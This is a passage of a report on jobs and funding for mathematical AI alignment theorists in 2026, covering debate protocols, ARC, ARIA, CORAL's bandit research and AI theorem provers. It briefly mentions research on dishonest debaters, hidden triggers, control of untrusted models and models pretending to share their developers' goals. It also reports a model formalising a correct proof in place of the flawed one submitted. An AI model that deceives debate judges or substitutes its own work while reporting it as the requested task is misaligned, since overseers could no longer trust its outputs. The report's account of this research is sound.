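| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 59 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | 770 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 125,000 |

Checking every sub-claim at the bottom level would mean looking at about 970,000 of them.

The protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. In the earlier protocol, Bob has a way to beat any dishonest strategy Alice chooses, but it can depend on her strategy in complicated ways. That protocol could also give wrong results on a small fraction of questions. In the new protocol, honest play is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Bob can also compute his sampling probabilities efficiently.

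But the restriction on Alice is severe. In a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000, so one level of debate could take 1,000 attempts. Long deductive arguments, including most mathematical proofs, have this structure. Li and colleagues regard the restriction as natural because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many fuzzy human judgements all being right. That is reasonable for social science but less reassuring for a safety argument about a complicated machine, where one overlooked fault can matter more than all the evidence that the machine is safe.

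They also prove that no protocol can do much better under the usual assumptions. If the best way to break up a question has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find the flaw. To do much better, theorists will have to assume something about how people judge, and a useful mathematical description of human judgement would be new.

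Other papers from 2026 take different directions. *How to Avoid Debate* drops the second debater and has a single AI system prove its answer to a weak verifier, using methods cryptographers developed for checking outsourced computations. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that debaters who stay honest and on topic can still leak unwanted information through the transcript. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that debate theory should be mainly about learning.

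Research on debate is therefore no longer confined to one small group. The papers can't be used to count paid positions, though, because many of these authors may have ordinary university salaries.

The institute's list also includes questions from ARC's research. The institute wants ways to estimate the probability of rare events, with or without sampling, and a proof of a conjecture by Eric Neyman, formerly of ARC, which formalises the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason. Another question, about when one can defend a model against hidden triggers, comes from a 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues. A probability theorist could pursue ARC's questions at a university with the institute's money. This overlap is better evidence of shared demand than anything in ARIA's programme, although the list doesn't show that the institute funded any of the research.

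### How long the grants last and who can hold them

*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) recommends that projects generally last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if the institute funds them directly. The Tübingen grant will pay five people full time for two years. Amii's two researchers each receive $165,000 for one year, with an option to extend for another.

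A grant can pay postdocs and doctoral students, but it isn't meant to cover a whole four-year doctorate. The institute normally wanted projects to begin about two weeks after signing, though it agreed to allow time for recruitment. If one person costs £100,000 a year, the smallest grant would employ one postdoc for six months and the largest could employ five people for two years.

The terms favour people who already have a secure job. The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, which excludes most doctoral students and any postdoc whose contract ends before the grant does. Independent researchers can apply, but the institute usually pairs them with an organisation that receives and manages the money. If the lead moves to another university, the funding agreement ends, so a researcher with a better offer elsewhere may have to turn it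 down or leave the project's staff unpaid.

The institute wanted newcomers to the subject. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a message to users of the proof language Lean, Irving (2025) said a core aim was to bring in more experts in complexity theory, other areas of theory and software verification, including people who had never worked on safety. He thought verification specialists could secure the software on which AI safety depends and write machine-checked versions of theorems about safety. The government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, also welcomed people who were just beginning to explore the field.

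The answers to applicants' questions were more cautious. Career changers could apply, but approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the relevant field. The publicised theory awards fit that advice. Bergemann, Morris, Smolin and Dworczak seem to be new to alignment, but all four are established economists. As with ARIA's grants, most of the new jobs will probably be for junior researchers the award holders hire.

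The institute also employs its own researchers. It says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff but doesn't say how many work on theory, and in the careers notice on the fund's homepage it asks for "top talent" without mentioning mathematics. Some of its staff must be able to judge a proof, because staff help shortlisted applicants revise their proposals and then follow the funded projects, typically through monthly calls.

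## Where else can a theorist be paid?

Theorists without a job at ARC or a grant from ARIA or the Alignment Project can turn to smaller payers, mostly research non-profits, university groups and charitable foundations. Few of these seem to pay more than a handful of theorists. One small group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), has a fairly full public record of its research and funders. Its leader, Vanessa Kosoy, held one of ARIA's theory grants.

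### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

CORAL works in learning theory, the mathematics of how much data and computing a learner needs to perform well. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request, Kosoy says she wants to turn this into a theory of agents, which people could use to analyse exactly how an unaligned AI might cause harm and to prove, under stated assumptions, that an alignment method works.

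Learning theory gives its best guarantees when the truth is among the learner's initial hypotheses. Other agents undermine that assumption. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game many times, and each assumes that the other's strategy comes from a known list. The strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on the list itself. If Bob uses it, Alice's assumption about him is false. An AI system has the same difficulty when it deals with people or with AI systems as complicated as itself.

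The usual remedy is to assume nothing about the world and require only that the learner do about as well as the best of a fixed set of strategies. Learning theorists call such guarantees agnostic, and outside simple problems they often require too much data or computing. Kosoy instead lets each hypothesis describe only part of the world. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies this idea in a simple setting, bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees the result only of the arm it chose.

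In a robust bandit, a hypothesis h gives each arm x a credal set h(x), the same device that ARIA suggested for its modelling language. In every round an imaginary adversary picks any probability distribution P from the set, and chance then picks an outcome y from P. The learner receives a reward r(x, y). If h* is the true hypothesis, the best reward per round that anyone could guarantee is

V* = max over x of (min over P in h*(x) of the average of r(x, y)).

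The learner's regret after T rounds is T × V* minus its expected total reward.

For example, a shop chooses each morning between two couriers and earns one point if the day's parcel arrives on time. Courier B is on time with probability 60%. Courier A's probability lies between 50% and 90% and may change from day to day. The worst cases are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so V* is 0.6, and over 1,000 days the shop should earn close to 600 points. It doesn't know any of these numbers at the start. If it uses B throughout, its regret is zero, even if A would have delivered 900 parcels on time. Regret relative to the best courier in hindsight, as in an agnostic guarantee, would be 300 points. The shop may also use A while A does well, provided it notices soon enough when A gets worse.

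Kosoy and Pathak's theorem covers problems with infinitely many arms. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, in any number of dimensions, and unknown linear equations restrict which average outcomes each arm can have. They prove that a learner can run in polynomial time and keep its regret over T rounds to about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. No learner can make regret grow more slowly. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, or a thousandth of a point per round.

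The paper first gives a simpler method with a weaker bound. The learner keeps a region of guesses about which average outcomes are possible, and picks the arm with the best worst case inside that region. It plays this arm for a block of n rounds and averages the results, which leaves a random error of about 1/√n. If the average falls inside the region, the arm did about as well as the learner expected, and the block costs at most about √n in regret. If the average falls outside, the block may cost as much as n, but the learner has found out something new and enlarges the region. It can do so only about log n times. With T/n blocks in all, the regret is at most about

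n log n + T/√n.

For a million rounds, the best block length is about 10,000, and so is the bound, which is ten times worse than √T. The better method ends a block early once the evidence against the learner's guesses is strong enough. GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from notes Kosoy and Pathak had built up over several months.

They also prove that small changes make the problem NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast method. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex. This limit is awkward because a simplex is the shape formed by all the ways of dividing probability among a finite list of outcomes. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and programs often do well on typical examples of NP-hard problems.

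This theorem doesn't refer to human goals and is a long way from a safe AI system. Kosoy and Pathak call it a small step. Kosoy has a candidate alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, but proving that it works would presumably require learners for much richer settings than bandits. CORAL's other subjects are closer to what that proof would need. One is how learners take advantage of the world being made of reusable parts, which may explain why deep learning works as well as it does. Another is how an agent that reasons about its own thinking could avoid irreversible mistakes. The literature is small, with six papers listed in Shallow Review for Kosoy's agenda and ten for research on natural abstractions, a theory of how different minds arrive at the same concepts.

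### How CORAL has paid its researchers

Kosoy's agenda has had many funders. Kosoy's early advert, *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, offered a remote job to someone with a record of mathematical research. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. The employer was the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a small Israeli charity that works mainly on AI policy.

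The ARIA grant came next. According to ALTER's update at the end of 2024, ARIA contracted with AshGro, an American organisation that administers money for small projects. AshGro subcontracted to ALTER, which employed Kosoy. The rest of the team was in the United States. ARIA lists two of its members, Alexander Appel and Gergely Szucs, under a separate body with the same initials, the Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources project. The grant funded work on theories of learning from partly specified hypotheses, the subject of the 2026 theorem.

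Kosoy's employer, the charity ALTER, was short of money at the time, and Kosoy's pay depended partly on its survival. ALTER reported that contracts with ARIA and the research institute RAND would supply nearly all its income for 2025, and that it didn't know whether they would continue after October. It had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, and got only a small early grant. Two people judging the application raised objections unrelated to mathematics: one said that Israel was not a priority country, and the other that organisations with several aims were hard to evaluate.

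By mid-2025 CORAL was a separate organisation with new funding, as ALTER (2025) announced, though ALTER still handled some of its administration. Szucs had left to do something unrelated to mathematics or alignment. In her funding request, Kosoy put the team at two, herself and Appel, and its spending over the previous year at about $400,000. If there were two people throughout, that is $200,000 each, including overheads as well as salary. She named five sources:

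- ARIA
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Long-Term Future Fund, another grant-maker for this field
- MIRI, which closed its own theory team in 2024
- a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where all of it goes

CORAL requested a year's pay and costs for a third researcher through Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, but raised nothing there. It seems to have found the money elsewhere, because Vinayak Pathak gives CORAL as his only affiliation on the October 2026 paper.

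ARIA now lists Kosoy's grant as closed, but her job continued. ALTER said in its mid-2026 update that "AISI / ARIA" and Open Philanthropy are funding her salary and research team until about the end of 2027. "AISI / ARIA" probably refers to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads and ARIA helps fund. Kosoy and Pathak thank ARIA and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy.

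CORAL is therefore a rare documented case of a theory group that continued after a grant ended. The evidence is weaker because ARIA was among the backers both times. The researcher involved also had an established agenda and many contacts among funders. The record is less encouraging for newcomers, since an open appeal for one more salary attracted no donors.

### Foundation grants

Foundations pay theorists through open calls as well as grants to groups they already know. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40m over five months, more than three times what the foundation had spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Grants ranged from credits for using AI models to seed money for a new organisation. The foundation welcomed experts in other fields who had barely thought about the subject. Applicants began with a 300-word expression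 of interest (Open Philanthropy, 2025).

This call was open to theorists, as Open Philanthropy's guide to it included theoretical approaches to alignment. The guide covered 21 research areas, marking some as favourites and others as areas where proposals would have to meet a high bar. The favourites included jailbreaks, tests of methods for controlling untrusted models, and experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Theorists were competing for the $40m mostly against people who wanted to run experiments. The call closed on April 15, 2025.

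Schmidt Sciences, one of the Alignment Project's backers, also has its own AI Safety Science programme. One of the programme's two-year grants pays for a postdoc at the University of California, Irvine, which the Relational Cognition Lab advertised as a *post-doc position in the science of AI cognition*. The postdoc will run experiments and build computational models of how people and language models make moral decisions. The lab asked for a background in computational cognitive science, so most mathematicians could not get this job. The programme may pay theorists elsewhere.

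Smaller personal grants allow a theorist to work without an employer. Abram Demski lost his post at MIRI in 2024 and had found funding by the following year. According to his *Understanding Trust project update*, he used it in 2025 to supervise four people through AI Safety Camp, a part-time training programme, record their meetings and continue his own research. He wrote the update mainly because Manifund asked him for one. This is less demanding than the monthly calls that the UK AI Security Institute holds with its grant holders, but a personal grant of this kind comes without colleagues or a promise of renewal.

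### Non-profits and universities

Topos Research UK, a non-profit for applied category theory, still had an active ARIA grant when Kosoy's had closed. David Jaz Myers leads the project. His team is to develop a mathematical framework that lets engineers, the people affected and computer assistants work together to model the place where an AI system will operate, and to define file formats for storing these models. ARIA lists three other Topos researchers on the project (Owen Lynch, Sophie Libkind and David Spivak) and one academic at the University of Florida, but doesn't say how much of their time the grant pays for.

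Lynch also appears on the team of Sam Staton's ARIA project at Oxford, and Matteo Capucci, who has his own grant, is on the team of another project based in Scotland and Southampton. More than one group evidently wants category theorists, but the same programme funds all of these groups.

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, wants AI that is safe by design, but the project that the Alignment Project funds there is mainly building and training rather than theory. According to the UK AI Security Institute, one part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own aims. Another component tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. A theorist could help work out what checking a hypothesis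 in ordinary language guarantees, but the award doesn't show that LawZero has hired anyone for that.

Universities offer a few fellowships that fit mathematicians better. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley has offered research fellowships to people with a doctorate in computer science, statistics, mathematics or theoretical economics. CHAI's *Work With Us* gives the length as two years, renewable up to three. Fellows need strong publications but no earlier work on the control of AI. Pay follows Berkeley's own scales, which suggests that employers are not competing on salary for these researchers. The advert is old, so it shows what such a post looks like but not whether one is vacant.

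The practical route to a doctorate may be to find a supervisor whose usual subject is close enough to the student's alignment research, as Kosoy has done. According to her profile page, *Vanessa Kosoy*, she is a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel, and her doctoral research is also her work for CORAL. Moran is a learning theorist, and robust bandits are a respectable topic in learning theory regardless of one's views on AI risk. A student who takes this route earns a qualification that other learning theorists recognise, which matters if alignment funding runs out. The route works less well for questions that don't fit an established academic field.

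### Training places

Most of these payers want people who can already do research, and training programmes are one way to learn how. MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, puts every mentor in its ARC stream in a category called "Theoretical Alignment and Formal Methods".

The stream is unusually close to a job. Participants work in ARC's Berkeley office and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, often two or three. MATS expects a typical participant to spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their projects. Most projects are theoretical, such as devising a mechanistic estimation algorithm or finding a counterexample to someone else's. Applicants must be open to joining ARC full time by September 2027, so in effect ARC uses the stream, like its visiting posts, to look for future staff.

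MATS has published another version of the stream with somewhat different entry requirements. Applicants to that version need mathematics at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university and the ability to do productive research without a formal statement of the problem. In the version for the winter 2026 cohort, a background in physics or computer science is also accepted, and the ability to work without a formal problem is only preferred. This opens the stream to more people who are good at solving problems but have never had to invent them. The other version also listed George Robinson as a mentor. He had left ARC, was working independently and wanted to lead a group in London on the same research.

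Neither description gives the number of places, or how many earlier participants went on to paid theory posts. The winter version's five mentors are ARC's full-time researchers as of September 2026. If each took one or two participants, there would be five to ten places, but that is a guess. ARC has added about one researcher every year and a half, so unless it grows much faster, most participants will have to look for work elsewhere. Few other MATS streams are likely to suit them. Of the other winter 2026 streams that MATS displays, seven are labelled "Empirical" and two "Theory", including one with both labels.

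Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, runs fellowships for researchers from other disciplines. In mid-2025 one of its participants, Matthias Mayer, was working under Kosoy. Earlier that year Kosoy had asked online whether people would be interested in a mentorship programme for her agenda, and she has since marked the post as closed. Iliad, which organises conferences on the mathematics of alignment, offers a place to publish and meet people. Demski wrote a paper for its 2024 conference with two of his four AI Safety Camp students, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, as co-authors. A paper gives a newcomer something to show an employer like ARC, but it doesn't provide a wage, and the update doesn't mention any of the four students getting a paid post.

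A fellowship of a few months is too short to count as a position by the rule used here. These programmes increase the number of people who can do the work, and perhaps improve their chances of meeting a funder, but they don't create lasting jobs.

### How few funders there are

The small payers are less independent of one another than they look. The table omits training places and covers only what each payer has made public about the posts described above.

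| Payer | Work | Paid places | Length | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Learning theory | Two or three | To about the end of 2027 | UK AI Security Institute, ARIA, Coefficient Giving |
| Topos Research UK | Category theory for world models | Four people named, time unknown | End of 2027 at the latest | ARIA |
| LawZero | An AI system meant to be safe by design | Number of theorists unknown | Probably two years at most for this grant | Alignment Project |
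| UC Irvine lab | Cognitive science of moral decisions | One, not for a theorist | Two-year grant | Schmidt Sciences |
| CHAI | Research on the control of AI | Unknown | Two years, renewable up to three | Unclear |
| Demski's grant | Theory of trust between agents | One | 2025, with plans for 2026 | Donors through Manifund |

ARIA funds Topos, has funded CORAL's research through other organisations, and contributes to the fund that supports LawZero. Schmidt Sciences pays for the Irvine postdoc and contributes to the same fund. Timaeus (2026), an interpretability group of about 20 people that advertised a theorist's post at $80,000 to $200,000, also names Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute as funders. ARIA and the institute both spend British government money, so that government and one American foundation fund much of this work.

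Shared funders have some benefit for theorists, because a funder that already knows a group's work can step in quickly when another grant ends. Something like this may have happened to CORAL. But a single decision can also affect several employers at once. A British spending review that cut both ARIA and the institute would hurt Topos, CORAL and LawZero's project together, and a theorist who lost a post at one of them could not count on the others to be hiring.

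CORAL's money runs out at about the same time as ARIA's programme ends, so Kosoy's team may be looking for a new grant just when ARIA's other theorists are. Smaller donors such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund could cover some of the shortfall, as they have before. ALTER, which still pays Kosoy's salary, tentatively expects funding for its policy work until the end of 2028, a year longer than for her mathematics.

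## Do AI systems that prove theorems raise or lower the demand for human theorists?

GPT-6 Astra's improvement to CORAL's bandit theorem was a small result by the standards of late 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The model therefore succeeded on about one problem in eleven.

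OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing behind an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each success took about 32 hours in total. The most famous problems took far more computing. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it used millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carried a $1m prize.

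One of the October results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to hard problems. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Moshkovitz is a complexity theorist, and the UK AI Security Institute has been trying to interest complexity theorists in debate.

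OpenAI warned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors, and it withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof language Lean, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three came with Lean code. About 42% of the main results had Lean code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

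On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Claude's attempts at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, as 17 million lines of code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof.

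They checked the proof much as Dalrymple wanted a gatekeeper to check a controller. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs then checked an inert copy that malicious code in the original could not affect. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, one checker took 28 minutes on 80 processing threads. Nobody had to trust Claude or follow its argument. This is good evidence for ARIA's bet that an untrusted AI system can search for a proof while simple software checks it, but it is not evidence about world models, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't need one.

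### Which parts of the work AI can do

Proving is now the most automated part of a theorist's work, at least when someone has already stated the problem precisely. Formalising, or rewriting a proof so that software can check it, is almost as automated. OpenAI reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) that its staff helped to formalise proofs that a model had generated.

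In September an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a well-known list of 100 formalisation challenges. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been working on the same theorem. His account of the news, Xena's *FLT* (2026), points out that the model used an argument from the 1990s, while he was formalising a more modern one. Ordinary mathematicians can use such tools too, and Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions for checking their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model.

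It is less clear how well AI chooses problems and makes conjectures. Some questions in the October release were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspected that the model had come up with those questions itself, Infobae reports, and OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked. Even if the model did, inventing a question that one can answer is easier than deciding which question matters. thezvi thinks nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at conjecturing, but expects this to change soon.

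The Riemann proof also needed a person to choose directions. Almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt, whereas Alpöge used his own expertise to steer Claude through many attempts. By his account, he could no longer keep up with Claude near the end. His case shows that a leading specialist can still add a lot, but it is weak evidence of what a typical postdoc could add.

AI systems can also translate existing definitions in bulk. The start-up Axiom Math used AI agents to turn the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The agents had to keep thousands of pages of definitions and theorems consistent. But mathematicians had been writing those definitions since 2005, so the project doesn't show that AI can invent good ones.

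A poor definition can do harm for a long time because later proofs depend on it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by seven specialists in formalisation (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), supports a large coordinated effort but warns that a careless one would probably do lasting damage. Axiom's founder, Karina Hong, similarly says AI agents need a reliable library to build on. If they are right, the people who design the first definitions in a new field matter more when AI can produce thousands of proofs from those definitions.

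### Proving the right statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and leave it to the human user. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write a complicated formula, name it after the Riemann hypothesis and prove it, even though it means something else.

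Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Somebody else had written the one-line statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Two separate tools then confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement.

OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is more contentious. In October the company announced a proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize Problem. The mathematician Peter Woit disputes this in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He argues that the proof gives only "weak existence", which roughly means that some limiting object exists, but without the properties physicists need. The official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes such a result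 on its own. If Woit is right, the theorem could be correct without being the one OpenAI's announcement suggested.

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that it is supposed to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

GPT-6 Astra was asked to translate into Lean a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. Astra instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Lean had therefore checked a sound proof of a true theorem, but not the submitted argument, which was still wrong.

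They found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one point the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses five, which makes the Lean result weaker. This doesn't mean that OpenAI's main theorem is false. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, by a somewhat different route from the paper. But a researcher who used the paper's stronger bound would be relying on something Lean had not checked.

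Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is strictly harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This protects human jobs less than it might seem to, because the result covers every possible text and people have no method that always works either. GPT-6 Astra found the discrepancy between four and five derivatives in 3 minutes and 24 seconds. Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma to worry about, so people still did part of the audit, but perhaps a smaller part than the impossibility result suggests.

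Specification matters even more in alignment than in number theory. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and the UK AI Security Institute is still looking for a workable definition of an honest debater. An AI prover can work out what follows from a proposed definition, and perhaps find a counterexample showing that it is flawed. Someone still has to decide whether a definition that passes these tests captures what people wanted from a safe system.

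However, explaining AI proofs may be less useful in alignment than in mathematics, where many people want it done because they value understanding as well as answers. A power company using a certified controller would mainly need to know that the theorem was true and that its assumptions matched the grid, so it could accept an unreadable proof. ARC also expects that people won't be able to understand some of its explanations of neural networks, but would still use them to calculate a number. The case for hiring theorists in alignment therefore depends more on their judgement about theorem statements than on their ability to explain proofs.

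### Fewer theorists, or more theory?

Suppose a theorist spends half of each project on proving and formalising, and AI cuts that time to almost nothing. Each theorist can then finish twice as many projects, so funders will need fewer theorists unless they want at least twice as much theory. If proving and formalising took 90% of the time, funders would have to want ten times as much theory to need the same number of theorists.

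Alignment funders may not want that much more theoretical work. Their budgets are mostly fixed, and they can spend on computing instead of salaries. ARC has promised to hire more researchers, but it has also advertised for an automation lead, so even a theory-focused employer wants to replace some human labour.

Junior researchers are probably the most exposed, because professors often give postdocs well-defined problems within a larger plan, and AI is best at such problems. In October Dongryul Kim, a number theory postdoc in London, found that one of OpenAI's proofs bore directly on his research. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* report, says the proof simplified his work but offered no clear reason why the result was true. Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood it. He didn't lose his job, so his case shows a change in the work rather than a fall in employment.

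Replacing postdocs could also reduce the later supply of experienced theorists, because people usually learn to choose good problems by solving problems that someone else chose. Fields Medal winners warned in September 2026 that the AI companies' race to solve problems could break the chain by which mathematicians pass on their knowledge. Alignment theory is especially vulnerable because ARIA's theory grants, and probably the UK AI Security Institute's, create jobs mainly for junior staff. A funder that paid for computing instead of postdocs might get more theorems this year but have fewer people able to judge a specification in 2030.

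If AI does most of the proving, demand for human theorists could rise, because verification could make sense for many more programs and each one needs a specification. Without AI, verifying even the small seL4 operating-system core took a team of specialists years, and few customers would pay for that. ARIA has acted on this reasoning with its cybersecurity grants.

Those grants also show why more money may not create many more jobs. The lower cost of producing proofs attracted new money to formal work, but much of it goes to computing. The grants probably pay for about as much human work as ARIA's theory strand, which has a sixth of the money.

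New theorems also raise questions. On October 26 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a particular problem. Researchers had used it to argue that various other tasks must be slow, so those arguments need to be re-examined. A theorist could spend years on this, but an AI system could probably do it faster. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes to help people understand major AI results. This funding will support some mathematicians for a while, but not through posts in alignment research.

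On this evidence, demand will probably fall for theorists whose main strength is proving statements that others have written, and rise for those who can turn a vague safety requirement into a precise statement and spot what it leaves out. The rise is less certain because it depends on funders recognising that skill and paying for it, whereas the fall needs no new decision, since a professor can leave the next postdoc post unfilled. The rise also may not last long. Between August and November 2026, AI went from proofs that staff helped to formalise to a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and systems that improve this fast may soon be better at auditing specifications too.

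### Companies that want the same people

Companies that build AI for mathematics have far more money than the programmes that pay for alignment theory. Axiom, founded in March 2025, raised $200m in a single round the following March, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*. ARIA's £59m for Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project's £27m total about $115m. Axiom's round is more than 40 times the estimated total of ARIA's theory grants.

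Other start-ups, including Harmonic, Math Inc. and Theorem, also build AI for mathematics or work on verified software. The funding any of these companies has raised is a poor guide to its number of jobs, because training and running models can use up most of the money. It is an even worse guide to how many of the jobs would suit a theorist who doesn't program. Still, with $200m, Axiom can outbid a university that pays on a fixed scale, and probably a small charity such as ARC.

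There is no sign yet that such offers have raised pay for alignment theorists. ARC advertised the same pay range in 2025 as in 2022. But Axiom was only months old when the 2025 advert appeared and had not yet raised its $200m, so ARC's next advert will be a better test. A charity can't offer shares that might become valuable, so it may have to offer higher salaries or more freedom to choose problems instead.

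The large AI companies compete for the same people. Alpöge works at Anthropic, and OpenAI says it applied its model to the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. Hindustan Times describes such feats as a form of marketing. If that is their main purpose, the companies may want fewer mathematicians once the famous problems are solved or the public loses interest. Verified software has a more durable use, since banks and power stations will need secure code regardless of publicity.

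The companies could also enlarge the pool of people who can do alignment theory. Axiom's formalised Stacks Project gives other researchers a foundation for checking new work in algebraic geometry, but it would help little with ARC's probability problems or CORAL's learning theory. The training these companies give in formal methods is probably more useful. Someone who learns at Axiom how to organise millions of lines of definitions would suit the teams that build ARIA's modelling tools, but would find it harder to move to ARC without a background in probability or statistical physics.

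In the short run, companies building AI theorem provers seem more likely to draw people away from alignment theory than to bring them into it. Alignment theory has very few posts, and fewer still are open at any given time, so a proof engineer who wants to move into it may find nothing to apply for, however well trained they are. More people could move into alignment theory if start-ups fail or cut staff while safety funders still have money. But most of ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, so start-ups and alignment theory could also lose jobs at the same time.

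Some mathematicians may avoid AI companies on principle. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of more than 700 files at once a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Mathematicians who agree might prefer a public grant for AI safety research to a job at an AI company, but the grant could still be partly funded by one, because OpenAI is one of the Alignment Project's backers.

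## How many such positions are there, and do people move between them?

Any count at the end of 2026 has to include Resolution, a non-profit that researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) founded in June 2026. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models with many redundant parameters learn. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, describes the non-profit's aim as alignment techniques that give people more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. The founders first called it Sequent, but after announcing it they discovered that a formal verification start-up, about a month older, already had that name. They discussed the clash with the start-up and announced the new name two weeks after their own launch, as Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. They opened a first hiring round at the same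 time.

Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites both theorists and experimenters to apply. According to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, $108m of the money is base funding, and the other $52m depends on hiring targets and computing needs. Suppose half of the $108m goes on computing, half of the staff are theorists, and each person costs $400,000 a year, the top of ARC's pay range. The base funding would then pay for about 68 person-years of theory, almost twice the 35 estimated for ARIA's theory strand. Most of those jobs were still unfilled in 2026, so they add little to a count of people already working.

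### An estimate, payer by payer

The table applies the counting rule from the first section, so visitors and professors' odd days count only towards person-years.

| Payer | People, low | People, middle | People, high | Person-years a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5–8 |
| ARIA theory strand | 4 | 7 | 30 | 5–30 |
| Alignment Project | 6 | 34 | 84 | 9–84 |
| Resolution | 3 | 10 | 20 | 3–20 |
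| CORAL, beyond those in the rows above | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2–5 |
| LawZero | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0–5 |
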